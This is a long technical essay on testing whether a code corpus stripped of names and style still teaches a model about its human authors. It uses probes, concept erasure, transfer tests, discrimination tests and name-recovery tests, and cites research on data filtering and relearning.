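The formula gives the missing maximum only if the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and only as the number of training examples approaches infinity. Cherubin notes that nobody can prove how fast the estimate converges without further assumptions. With too few examples, the nearest-neighbour error is usually too high, so the estimate overstates the protection. For the corpus with encrypted names, it would indicate near-perfect anonymity until the training data covered almost every possible encrypted string.

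The estimate also applies only to attackers who use the same features. Cherubin tried to avoid this restriction by using the full packet traces, but the estimates then converged so slowly that results from hand-designed features contradicted them. For WTF-PAD, tested on 9,000 visits to 100 web pages, the estimated minimum error was 70% with features from 2006, 60% with features from 2014 and 49% with the best features available. Cherubin thought that better features might be hard to find, since recent ones had brought little improvement against most defences. A year later, the deep network's error against WTF-PAD was below 10%. The data were different, and the theorem still holds for the old features, but 49% was a poor guide to what attackers could do. *DeepSE-WF* (2022) concludes that estimates from hand-designed features can severely overstate a defence's security, and uses learned features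 instead.

In *F-BLEAU*, Cherubin and colleagues extended the approach to any learning method whose error approaches the Bayes error on every distribution as the training data grow. Their tool runs several such methods and selects the one that converges fastest. The number of examples needed varies widely. For two simulated systems, each with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, the nearest-neighbour estimate came within 5% of the true value after 333 examples for one system and 152,698 for the other, which was noisier.

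Cherubin and colleagues also built a system to mislead their own method. It has two secrets, and neighbouring outputs always belong to different ones. The output completely reveals the secret, but at some sample sizes certain estimates were worse than random guessing. Code could cause the same problem, because two programs that differ only in writing `i = i + 1` or `1 + i` look almost identical, and that difference might be the best clue to who wrote them. They acknowledge that no estimator can guarantee its accuracy on a finite sample, and their tool provides no confidence intervals.

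A proven maximum has to come from the design of the canonicalizer instead. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) uses a measure called Bayes' capacity. If a mechanism turns input x into output y with probability M(x, y), its capacity is

C = Σ_y maxₓ M(x, y)

C is the largest factor by which seeing the output can improve any attacker's expected gain. A deterministic canonicalizer always turns a given program into the same output, so C is the number of different forms it can produce. If it reduced all programs to eight forms, a program could leak at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits to any attacker. But a canonicalizer that preserves behaviour needs at least one form for every behaviour, which makes C far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

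### What a failure does support

A failed test supports a limit on how well a particular attacker can do with a particular amount of data and a particular label. If the 240 results are independent, the 7.1% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 11%. A careful report would therefore state that this random forest, trained on seven programs by each of 30 contestants, can name the author of one more program at most about 11% of the time. The limit does not apply to a larger network, an attacker with fifty programs per author, or an attempt to predict the author's country.

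The researcher can make the result more informative by training the classifier on increasing amounts of data. If the error is still falling when the files run out, more files would probably have lowered it further. The researcher can also plant a weak artificial clue in the canonicalized files. If the classifier misses it, its failure to find real clues is very little evidence that they are absent. If the classifier detects the planted clue but no real ones, that is some evidence that the files contain no real clues of similar strength and kind.

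Extending the limit to all attackers requires an estimate of how far the tested classifier falls short of the best possible one. *Lower Bounds on the MMSE of Adversarially Inferring Sensitive Features* (2025) includes terms for this shortfall and for sample size in its limits on an attacker's error. On one simulated dataset, the shortfall in squared error was about 0.126 for linear models and 0.0006 for a small neural network. The researchers could estimate it because they had chosen the distribution and could generate a million samples from it. Nobody knows the distribution of code, so any value for the shortfall would be an assumption.

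## Probing models trained on the canonicalized corpus

An AI system trained on a canonicalized corpus would learn from millions of unlabelled files, so it could pick up clues too weak for a classifier trained on a few hundred labelled programs to detect. Researchers can look for these clues by training a model on the corpus and then probing it, which means training a small classifier on the model's activations.

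### From corpus to probe

The researchers train the model from random weights on the canonicalized corpus alone, usually to predict the next token. They then freeze its weights, run it on other canonicalized programs whose authors they know, and record the activations at each layer. Finally, they train a probe to predict the author, region or skill from those activations.

The labelled programs should not come from the corpus, because the model may have memorized its training files. A probe for region or skill also needs different people in its training and test sets, as a trait predictor does. When dozens of layers are probed, the best one may score well by chance. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes language models for authorship information, avoids this when comparing models by probing each one at a fixed depth, two thirds of the way through the network.

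No one appears to have published a probing experiment on a model trained on canonicalized code. The closest example comes from chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model on the moves of 16 million games between people. A linear probe on the model's activations then distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Excluding players rated in between made the task easier, but the model had learned about skill without any labels. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so an estimate of skill helps predict the next one. In code, an estimate of the author's habits could similarly help a model predict the rest of a file.

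By the data-processing inequality, the activations for a single program cannot contain more information about its author than the program does, but they can make that information much easier to use. A model trained on millions of files may have learned which coding habits often occur together, and can combine many weak signs of them into a few numbers. A probe might then need only a few hundred labelled programs to link those numbers to the author's region. Like a successful classifier, a successful probe shows that the programs contain information about region. With suitable controls, it also shows that ordinary training makes that information easier to find.

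### What to compare the probe with

The most important control is an untrained model of the same architecture. Random weights preserve much of the information in a program, so a probe can often do well on a model that has had no training. The best skill probe was right 69.3% of the time on Karvonen's untrained chess model and 90.5% on the trained one, so training accounts for about 21 percentage points. In a corpus test, a high score on the untrained model would still be evidence against individual anonymity, but it would be little evidence of what the trained model had learned.

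Researchers can also retrain the probe on shuffled labels, as in the earlier classifier tests, and its accuracy should fall to chance. *Represented but misread* shuffles labels within groups of items from the same source.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use random labels differently, to measure how much a probe can memorize. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

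| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was hardly better on the real labels but much better at memorizing. The equivalent control for an author trait is to assign authors to random groups, as described earlier for trait predictors.

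*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

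A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the activations, so it can miss information that depends on which activations occur together. Suppose one activation is on when a program uses recursion and another when it uses `printf`. Programmers from one region use both or neither, equally often, and programmers from another use exactly one, choosing each equally often. Each activation is then on in half of the programs from either region, so a linear probe trained on log loss learns nothing. A non-linear probe can use the combination to identify the region every time.

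The choice of probe depends on the claim being tested. A test of whether the information is present should include the strongest probes available. A linear probe is better for testing whether the model already represents the information in a simple form.

### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with description length, the total number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This total includes the bits needed to learn how the labels relate to the activations.

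The simplest version sends the labels in S blocks. Both sides know the activations but only the sender knows the labels. The first block contains t₁ labels, each from one of K classes, and costs log₂ K bits per label because nobody has learned anything yet. Both sides then train the same probe on the first block and use its predictions to compress the second. They retrain on both blocks, compress the third, and so on. The total is

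L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ₌₁^(S−1) log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 programs from two equally common regions, and compares a trained model with an untrained one:

| Labels sent | Bits per label, trained | Bits per label, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
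| Next 100 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Next 200 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Last 600 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total bits** | **600** | **680** |

The two probes perform equally well on the last block. The trained model's total code length is shorter because its activations make the region easier to learn from a few examples.

Sending the labels without any probe would take 1,000 bits. The probe reduces this by 400 bits, so each program carries at least 0.4 bits about the region on average. Usable information depends only on the log loss after training and gives a higher minimum here, 0.5 bits. Description length is therefore more useful for comparing models than for setting a minimum on leakage. As with training and test sets, all of a person's programs should go into the same block.

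Voita and Titov also tested a version of description length that directly counts the size of the probe, and the results agreed. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was 96.3% accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels and 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech. But encoding the random labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of the ten probe designs, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

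Description length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's lowest layer with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but description length rose by about half, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

### Models that have already learned from human text

Probing an existing code model would take less compute than training one from scratch. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) notes that many authorship classifiers start from such models, including CodeBERT, and that developers train these models on massive collections of text. The models may therefore encode a lot of information about people before they process any canonicalized code. If a probe on such a model predicts the author's region, the clue must be in the program, but a model trained only on the canonicalized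 corpus might never have learned to detect it.

In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) used scholarly prose to probe models fine-tuned to recognise authors and an off-the-shelf model trained for text search. Features of style such as word length and punctuation were similarly easy to read at every layer of every model, so fine-tuning on authorship had not created this information.

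Work on code has the same limitation. Dipongkor and colleagues found that programs by the same author form distinct clusters in the representations of DeepSeek-Coder, a language model for code. But the model was trained on ordinary code and text, so the clusters do not show what a model would learn from a canonicalized corpus. There appears to be no published work that probes a frozen code model for the gender, region or skill of the code's authors.

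Even a model with random weights can inherit information from human text through its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. DeepSeek-Coder's tokenizer splits `addTwoNumbers` into four pieces and Code Llama's splits it into three, because their vocabularies of common fragments differ. Researchers should build a new tokenizer from the canonicalized corpus or feed the model single bytes.

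### A trait that seemed to be gone

Besides measuring a trait, developers can train a model to discard it. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested adversarial training, a common way of doing this, and found that the trait survived.

Their model had an encoder, which turned a tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier that used the numbers for a task such as deciding whether the tweet was positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict a trait of the author from the same numbers. The adversary learned to reduce its own loss, while the encoder learned to reduce

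task loss − adversary's loss

The encoder removed information that helped the adversary while keeping information that helped with the task. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data, so always guessing the same label would be right half the time.

During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Judged by the adversary alone, the trait had disappeared. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output:

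| Task | Trait | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the sentiment experiment, the adversary scored 49.0% and the new classifier 56.0%, although both had the same design and used the same data. With 10,000 test tweets, the margin of error is only about one point. The new classifier scored 59.7% on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

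The adversary probably fell to chance accuracy because the encoder kept changing during training. Whenever the adversary learned to use a clue, the encoder could change how it represented that clue. The clues were still there, so a new classifier could learn them once the encoder was fixed. Overfitting does not explain the new classifiers' success, because they also beat chance on the tweets used in the adversarial training, with up to 64.3% accuracy.

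Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the new classifier's accuracy on race fell to 54.8%, but with ten the model could no longer learn its main task. No method removed the traits completely in every setting.

The race labels came from an earlier system that predicted race from a user's location and words, so they partly describe dialect. The gender and age data came from only 436 people, and the classifiers may have recognised some of them individually. These problems make it less clear what the classifiers recovered, but a new classifier could still find a signal that the adversary had missed. A builder who adjusts a canonicalizer until one classifier fails could likewise leave a signal that another classifier can find.

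### Erasing a concept from activations

Later researchers looked for a way to remove a trait that came with a proof. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that a linear probe trained on log loss, or any similar convex loss, is useless exactly when every class has the same average activations. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

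r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations for one program and μ is the average over all programs. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from x. With two groups, this removes at most one direction.

LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance on short biographies represented by the language model BERT. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

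The guarantee does not cover some simple rules. Suppose an activation is always 10 for programs from one region, but for another region it is 9 in 90% of programs and 19 in the rest. Both averages are 10, so LEACE would leave the activation unchanged. Yet ranking programs by this activation would place a program from the first region above one from the second 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about rankings, and adds that LEACE equalises the averages over the whole dataset but not within each type of task. Two regions could have the same averages overall but different ones in payroll software, so a probe trained only on payroll programs might still distinguish the regions.

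Non-linear probes can also recover information that LEACE leaves, as in the example with recursion and `printf`. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) described erasing information against such probes as largely an open problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) then tested earlier methods with several non-linear classifiers. After the best of these methods was applied, the classifiers still predicted race or gender 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about chance, but often made performance on the main task considerably worse.

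Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced that loss. When their method brought gender prediction from BERT's representations of biographies close to chance, profession could still be predicted with 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator. They prove that erasure is complete if the edited activations are independent of the trait and the original activations can be perfectly reconstructed from the edited ones and the trait. They acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not meet these conditions, so their evidence of erasure in actual models is still that classifiers failed to recover the trait.

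Other results suggest that this limitation is hard to avoid. The guarantee for the erasure function in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) holds only if the activations have finitely many possible values and their distribution is known. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every non-linear classifier without damaging other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. Their worst case is an encrypted label, like the encrypted names in the earlier example.

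Erasure can even add information. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended LEACE to remove all information available to quadratic classifiers. This slowed learning in simple networks, but it also injected more complex information about the labels, which more sophisticated networks learned to use.

Erasure is also a poor fit for a no-model-of-humans design because it needs a labelled example of everything it should remove. A developer could erase region and skill, but not a human habit that nobody had thought to label. Erasing activations also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who switches off the eraser gets the information back.

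### What the model uses

A probe can find information that the model does not use in its predictions. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can erase the information while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no visible effect, so the model relied on something in the erased directions.

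The size of such an effect depends on how cleanly the method removes the concept. An older method raised LLaMA's loss to 3.24 bits, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to damage to other information. In a separate experiment on BERT, erasing parts of speech harmed the model most at layer 11, although probes find them most easily in earlier layers. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to where the model uses the information.

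Researchers can also change the information instead of removing it. Karvonen subtracted the average activations for weak chess players from those for strong ones, and added the difference to the model's activations as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, subtracting a skill direction cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. These results are much stronger evidence that the model used its estimate of human skill than the 90.5% probe accuracy is.

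Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of a model into another. Kulumba and colleagues ran their models on a passage by the wrong author, then replaced one layer's activations with those from a passage by the right one. If the model then treated the passage as the right author's, that layer already held the information the model needed. Models that compared passages by averaging over all the words had gathered this information by the early to middle layers, while models that compared words individually gathered it later. The probes had not revealed this difference because style was readable at every layer.

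A researcher could erase the direction that predicts region while the model predicts canonicalized programs, and compare the increase in loss with the increase from erasing random directions. The programs from each region should be similar, so that the eraser does not remove information about the type of software instead.

If the loss doesn't rise, the information may still be available for later use. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of players with a given rating, including their mistakes. They selected positions where the model blundered at low ratings but chose the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating, even though the model chose the best move 14.4% of the time in the lowest group of ratings and 89.4% in the highest.

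Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which contains 8.2% of the model's parameters, and accuracy in the lowest group rose to 82.8%. The model already contained the information it needed, and this small change let it use that information. A code model might likewise contain an unused estimate of the skill of the programmers whose code it was trained on, and start using it after a little further training on tasks about people. For a system meant to contain no information about people, a successful probe is therefore a warning even if erasing the information doesn't change the model's current predictions.

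## Measuring what a corpus teaches about people in general

Most of the classifiers and probes described so far predict something about a program's author. Three other tests measure what a corpus teaches about people in general. A transfer test checks whether training on the canonicalized corpus helps a model learn about people later. A discrimination test measures how well a classifier can tell the corpus from programs that no person wrote. A recovery test measures how much of the deleted material, such as variable names, a model can restore.

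Researchers have for years run recovery tests on stripped binaries, which are heavily canonicalized code. The closest transfer experiments used ordinary code, artificial symbols or prose, and the closest discrimination experiments used code with little or no canonicalization. Results from these transfer and discrimination experiments are more useful for designing the tests than for predicting what a canonicalized corpus would show.

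### The transfer test

A transfer test compares two models with the same architecture, training method and computing budget. One trains on the canonicalized corpus and the other on a reference corpus that matches it as closely as possible but contains as little human authorship as possible.

The researcher then fine-tunes both models on the same questions about people and compares how quickly they learn. Description length, introduced earlier for probes, can measure this if each model retrains after every block of answers. A model's total code length is

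L(M) = −Σᵢ log₂ p(answer i | question i, blocks already learned)

and the head start from the canonicalized corpus is

T = L(M_reference) − L(M_canonicalized)

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions about people's daily lives. The figures below are invented:

| Answers | Bits per answer, reference | Bits per answer, canonicalized |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 300 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
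| Last 600 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Total bits** | **730** | **610** |

The head start is 120 bits. A researcher could also measure it in examples. If a model trained on the canonicalized corpus needs 600 answers to reach a given loss and a model without that training needs 1,000, the head start is 400 answers.

Some of this head start may have nothing to do with people. Programs contain error messages in English, so a model trained on them may be better at reading the questions. The researcher can check this by repeating the test with questions about something else, such as minerals. If the head start on those questions is 80 bits, only the other 40 bits are evidence of knowledge about people.

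Some tasks should not involve language. For example, both models could learn to predict a household's hourly electricity use. A model that had learned about the seven-day week and the working day from calendar and payroll code should need fewer examples.

A general measure of structure, such as the one in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cannot replace this test, because a high value does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

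### Why the reference corpus matters

Training on almost any structured data can make human language easier to learn, even if the data contain nothing about people. Comparing the model trained on canonicalized code with one that had no earlier training would take fewer resources, but it would not separate this general benefit from the effect of information about people in the code.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models for 500 steps on strings of interleaved brackets, then on ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, the brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training. Nine of 12 combinations of model size and text collection gained at least 0.6 points on the average of ten benchmarks. Models that spent the 500 steps on more ordinary text gained almost nothing, so the extra training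 does not explain the gains. The researchers attribute the gains to practice at retrieving items from far back in a sequence, which code could also teach.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that at most 20 million tokens of artificial data could replace a much larger amount of ordinary text. Without a reference corpus, researchers using a transfer test could mistake the general skills a model learns from such data for knowledge of people.

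Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about these gains in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They reproduced an earlier result in which artificial data lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 5.4%. When they changed the scale of the random starting weights, the models with and without artificial data both improved, but the one without it improved more, which closed the gap. With the best starting weights for each method, artificial data still helped when the models then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of language, but the advantage had disappeared by one billion.

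The two studies are hard to compare because Yamaguchi and colleagues report benchmark scores, while Stern and colleagues rely mainly on prediction loss. Stern and colleagues also note that Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights. For a transfer test, the safest design would tune the starting weights separately for each model, repeat the training several times, and use small amounts of human data. A large amount could hide a real head start, because models gradually forget their earlier training. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, models lost what they had learned from artificial data as language training went on.

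Stern and colleagues also tried ordinary GitHub code as the first stage. With a fixed computing budget, none of the first stages they tried lowered the final loss below that of a model trained only on natural language. This does not show whether code teaches a model about people, because the comparison model was trained on text written by people.

### Removing a subject and relearning it

Researchers who filter a subject out of training data often make a similar comparison, measuring how much material on that subject the filtered model needs to match a model trained on everything. In its main experiment, EleutherAI used a list of terms related to hazardous biology to remove about 8% of the documents. The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens about the subject. They could still use facts about it that appeared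 in their input. A system without models of humans might likewise reason about people once somebody described them to it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests a filter that is closer to canonicalization because it edits documents instead of discarding them. One version replaces each medical word or phrase with a placeholder, much as a renaming tool replaces the names in a program. Rathi and Radford then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 1/7,000 as much compute as the filtered model. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

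The results of a transfer test would be easier to interpret on a similar scale. A researcher could report how much ordinary human text would give a model the same head start as the whole canonicalized corpus. A corpus that helped the model as much as one novel would be much less worrying than one that helped it as much as a library.

The filtered models could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models were separating unfamiliar words from familiar ones, since they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model trained on canonicalized code might likewise recognise text about people because it is unfamiliar, even if the model has learned little about people. A test should therefore require the model to choose between specific claims about people, such as whether they usually eat lunch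 at noon or at midnight.

A model can also learn more about a subject from small remnants than their size suggests. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in those documents. A model could similarly learn human language from the error messages and menu labels in a code corpus.

Related material can partly replace what a filter removes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences with and without those from viruses, then tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral data improved 36% as much as the others, with a confidence interval of 13% to 60%. The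 filtered models presumably learned this from the proteins of other organisms. Similarly, if payroll and calendar programs were removed from a code corpus, a model could still learn some of the same information about people from other software.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but was at most about $80 for the largest model. Therefore, even a corpus that passed a strict transfer test would not prevent a model from learning about people if someone later trained it on human data.

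However, slow relearning does not prove ignorance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on text without medical documents, but at regular intervals they adjusted each model to predict some of the removed documents worse. A model of about one billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, while a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The first model relearned medicine about 20 times more slowly, even though it had processed more medical text than the second.

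*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) also shows that two models with identical outputs can relearn at different speeds, so speed alone does not measure how much information a filter removed. Comparing models trained identically apart from their data reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because the data can also affect how easily a model's weights can be adjusted.

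### Facts that no single file states

A learner might infer a fact about people by combining many files in a canonicalized corpus, even if no file states it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can make this kind of inference. The researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving that city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement identified any of the five. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average.

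Another of their experiments is closer to the weak habits in code. They trained models to predict individual flips of coins that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two types apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' answers about the coins were often wrong, but the probabilities they assigned were enough to identify which type of coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained on. Training had combined evidence from many examples, each almost uninformative on its own.

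Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought models of the time were unlikely to use it in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

These models also had a large advantage over one trained only on canonicalized code. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris and Sydney are, so it only had to match a code name to a known place. A model with no prior information about people would have to learn the concept of a working week from numbers in programs.

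Later work has the same limitation. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to explain later examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave more generally as if it lived in that century. The bird names could have this effect because the model had already learned a lot about the period. These results are therefore a better guide to what might happen if developers further trained an ordinary language model on canonicalized code than to what a model trained on code alone would learn.

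The same kind of test could work without any natural language. A researcher could give a model the start of a new, renamed function that multiplies hours by a rate, stopping before the number at which overtime begins. If the model assigns a much higher probability to 40 than a model trained on the reference corpus does, the first model has learned something about the working week. The researcher would need to vary the function and check that no similar one appears in the corpus, because otherwise the model might just be repeating a file.

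### Telling human programs from generated ones

Suppose a generator produced programs without any influence from facts about people, and no classifier could distinguish them from the canonicalized corpus. A learner could then get nothing from the human programs that it could not get from the generated ones, so it could not learn about people from either. But generators that are nearly free of such influence produce programs that are easy to tell from human ones for reasons other than what the human programs reveal about people.

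Compiler developers test their tools with random program generators, which produce valid code that has no purpose. A generated program might add, shift and compare arbitrary numbers, then print a total, whereas human programs sort lists, compress files and draw windows. A classifier could tell the two apart almost every time by what they do, even if the human programs contained nothing but mathematics.

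Language models learned to write useful programs from people. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* notes that different companies' models train on overlapping collections from GitHub and Stack Overflow. A model asked for a payroll function will probably start overtime at 40 hours and call its loop counter `i`. Because such facts and habits appear in both human and model code, a classifier cannot use them to tell the two apart, however much they reveal about people.

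A high score against language models is also hard to interpret, because a classifier that separates human-written from machine-written code may be detecting the machine's style. In the same study, eight models wrote C programs for a shared set of 4,000 tasks. A classifier then identified with 95.4% accuracy which of five models had written a program, where guessing would get 20%. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o 97.6% of the time. Subject matter cannot explain these results, since the tasks were the same for every model. Models trained on much the same human code can therefore still have recognisable styles.

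The study also reviews earlier attempts to distinguish human-written from machine-written code. One detector reached about 96% accuracy on programs by ChatGPT. Another averaged 84% across ten programming languages on programs by StarCoder2, an open model for code. A third had an F1 score of 0.95 on code by ten models, but this fell to 0.65 when a different model had paraphrased the code. Unless the researchers retrained the detector on paraphrased code, this drop is weak evidence that rewriting hides the source, as it would be with any fixed attacker.

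These experiments mostly used ordinary source code. The JavaScript study by Tihanyi and colleagues came closer to a test on canonicalized code, but it compared language models only with one another. Improta and colleagues compared human-written and machine-written functions in a renamed form, but they did not train a classifier to separate the two.

A better reference for small functions would come from a search program that tries short programs until it finds one that passes the same tests as the human function. The researcher would then canonicalize both. Any remaining difference would reflect how people write or how the search works, since both programs do the same thing. The search quickly becomes impractical as functions get longer, and it cannot remove human facts from the behaviour it has to reproduce.

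| Reference corpus | What else could produce a high score | Human information the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | Differences in purpose, length and algorithms | Little in principle, but it is hard to isolate |
| Programs by language models | The models' own style | Habits and facts that the models learned from people |
| Programs found by search | Habits of the search program | Facts about people in what the programs do |

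Using several references helps because each has different weaknesses. If a classifier separates human functions from both random programs and programs found by search, differences in purpose cannot explain both results. If it separates human payroll code from random programs but not from programs found by search, the code's purpose probably explains the difference.

The score is also a poor measure of how much a corpus teaches about people. If two corpora are the same size and a classifier tells them apart 90% of the time, Fano's inequality shows that a program reveals, on average, at least 0.53 bits about which corpus it came from, but that information may have nothing to do with people. A discrimination test is more useful for finding differences for a researcher to examine. For example, if the classifier relies on the order of comparisons, the corpus builder can add a rule that standardizes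 the order and test again.

### Restoring deleted names and types

Recovery tests try to undo the canonicalization. Decompilers already attempt to restore the types and names that compilation removed. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) reviews 66 studies of programs originally written in C.

Tools can often recover types without training examples. A binary's instructions show how many bytes a value occupies, whether the program uses it as a memory address, and whether division is signed. Older tools turn these clues into constraints and solve them. Since these tools have not learned from human code, everything they recover about a particular program comes from its binary and a few general rules. But a number's type mostly describes the program and reveals little about people.

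Variable names are harder. Rules can suggest one when a program passes a variable to a known library function. For example, in a call to `strcpy`, which copies text, one argument is the source and the other is the destination. Most variables have no such clue, so newer tools use models trained on code with its names intact. The training data for one of these tools, VarBERT, came from compiling each program twice, once with its names and once without, and matching the variables in the two versions.

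No single figure describes how well these tools work. Abusabha and Hwang found that researchers lack standard benchmarks and reliable correct answers to check output against, so results from different tools are hard to compare. Accuracy also depends on how closely new programs resemble the training data. One tool for function names does worse when the compiler has merged several functions into one. A model that writes English summaries of decompiled functions does worse on stripped programs, which suggests it relied partly on the names that stripping removes.

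A successful recovery test can overstate how much a canonicalized corpus teaches, because the recovery model brings its own knowledge of how people name things. The two contributions can be separated by measuring how well the model guesses names without seeing the program:

R = L(names, without the program) − L(names, with the program)

In an invented example, there are 65,536 possible names, so identifying one takes 16 bits if all are equally likely. A model trained on other people's code needs 9 bits per name, because it has learned that names such as `i` and `count` are common. Given the stripped program as well, it needs 5. Of the 11 bits saved, 7 come from the name frequencies it learned and 4 from the program.

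Even those 4 bits depend on the model's training. The model may predict that a variable was called `i` because the variable increases by one on each pass through a loop, but it learned this connection from code with names. A system trained only on canonicalized code would have nothing linking the same variable to `i`. R therefore shows that the stripped program contains information about the original name, but not that such a system could use it.

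Recovery models based on general-purpose language models make the separation harder, because they may have seen the original source code during training. A researcher can reduce this problem by testing on programs written after the model's training cutoff, or by training a smaller recovery model from scratch.

A version closer to a transfer test would take the two models trained on the canonicalized and reference corpora, train both to restore names from the same examples, and compare their code lengths. If the model trained on canonicalized code needed fewer examples, its training would have taught it something useful about naming. This could still be knowledge of programs, such as which variables act as counters, so the researcher should score different kinds of names separately.

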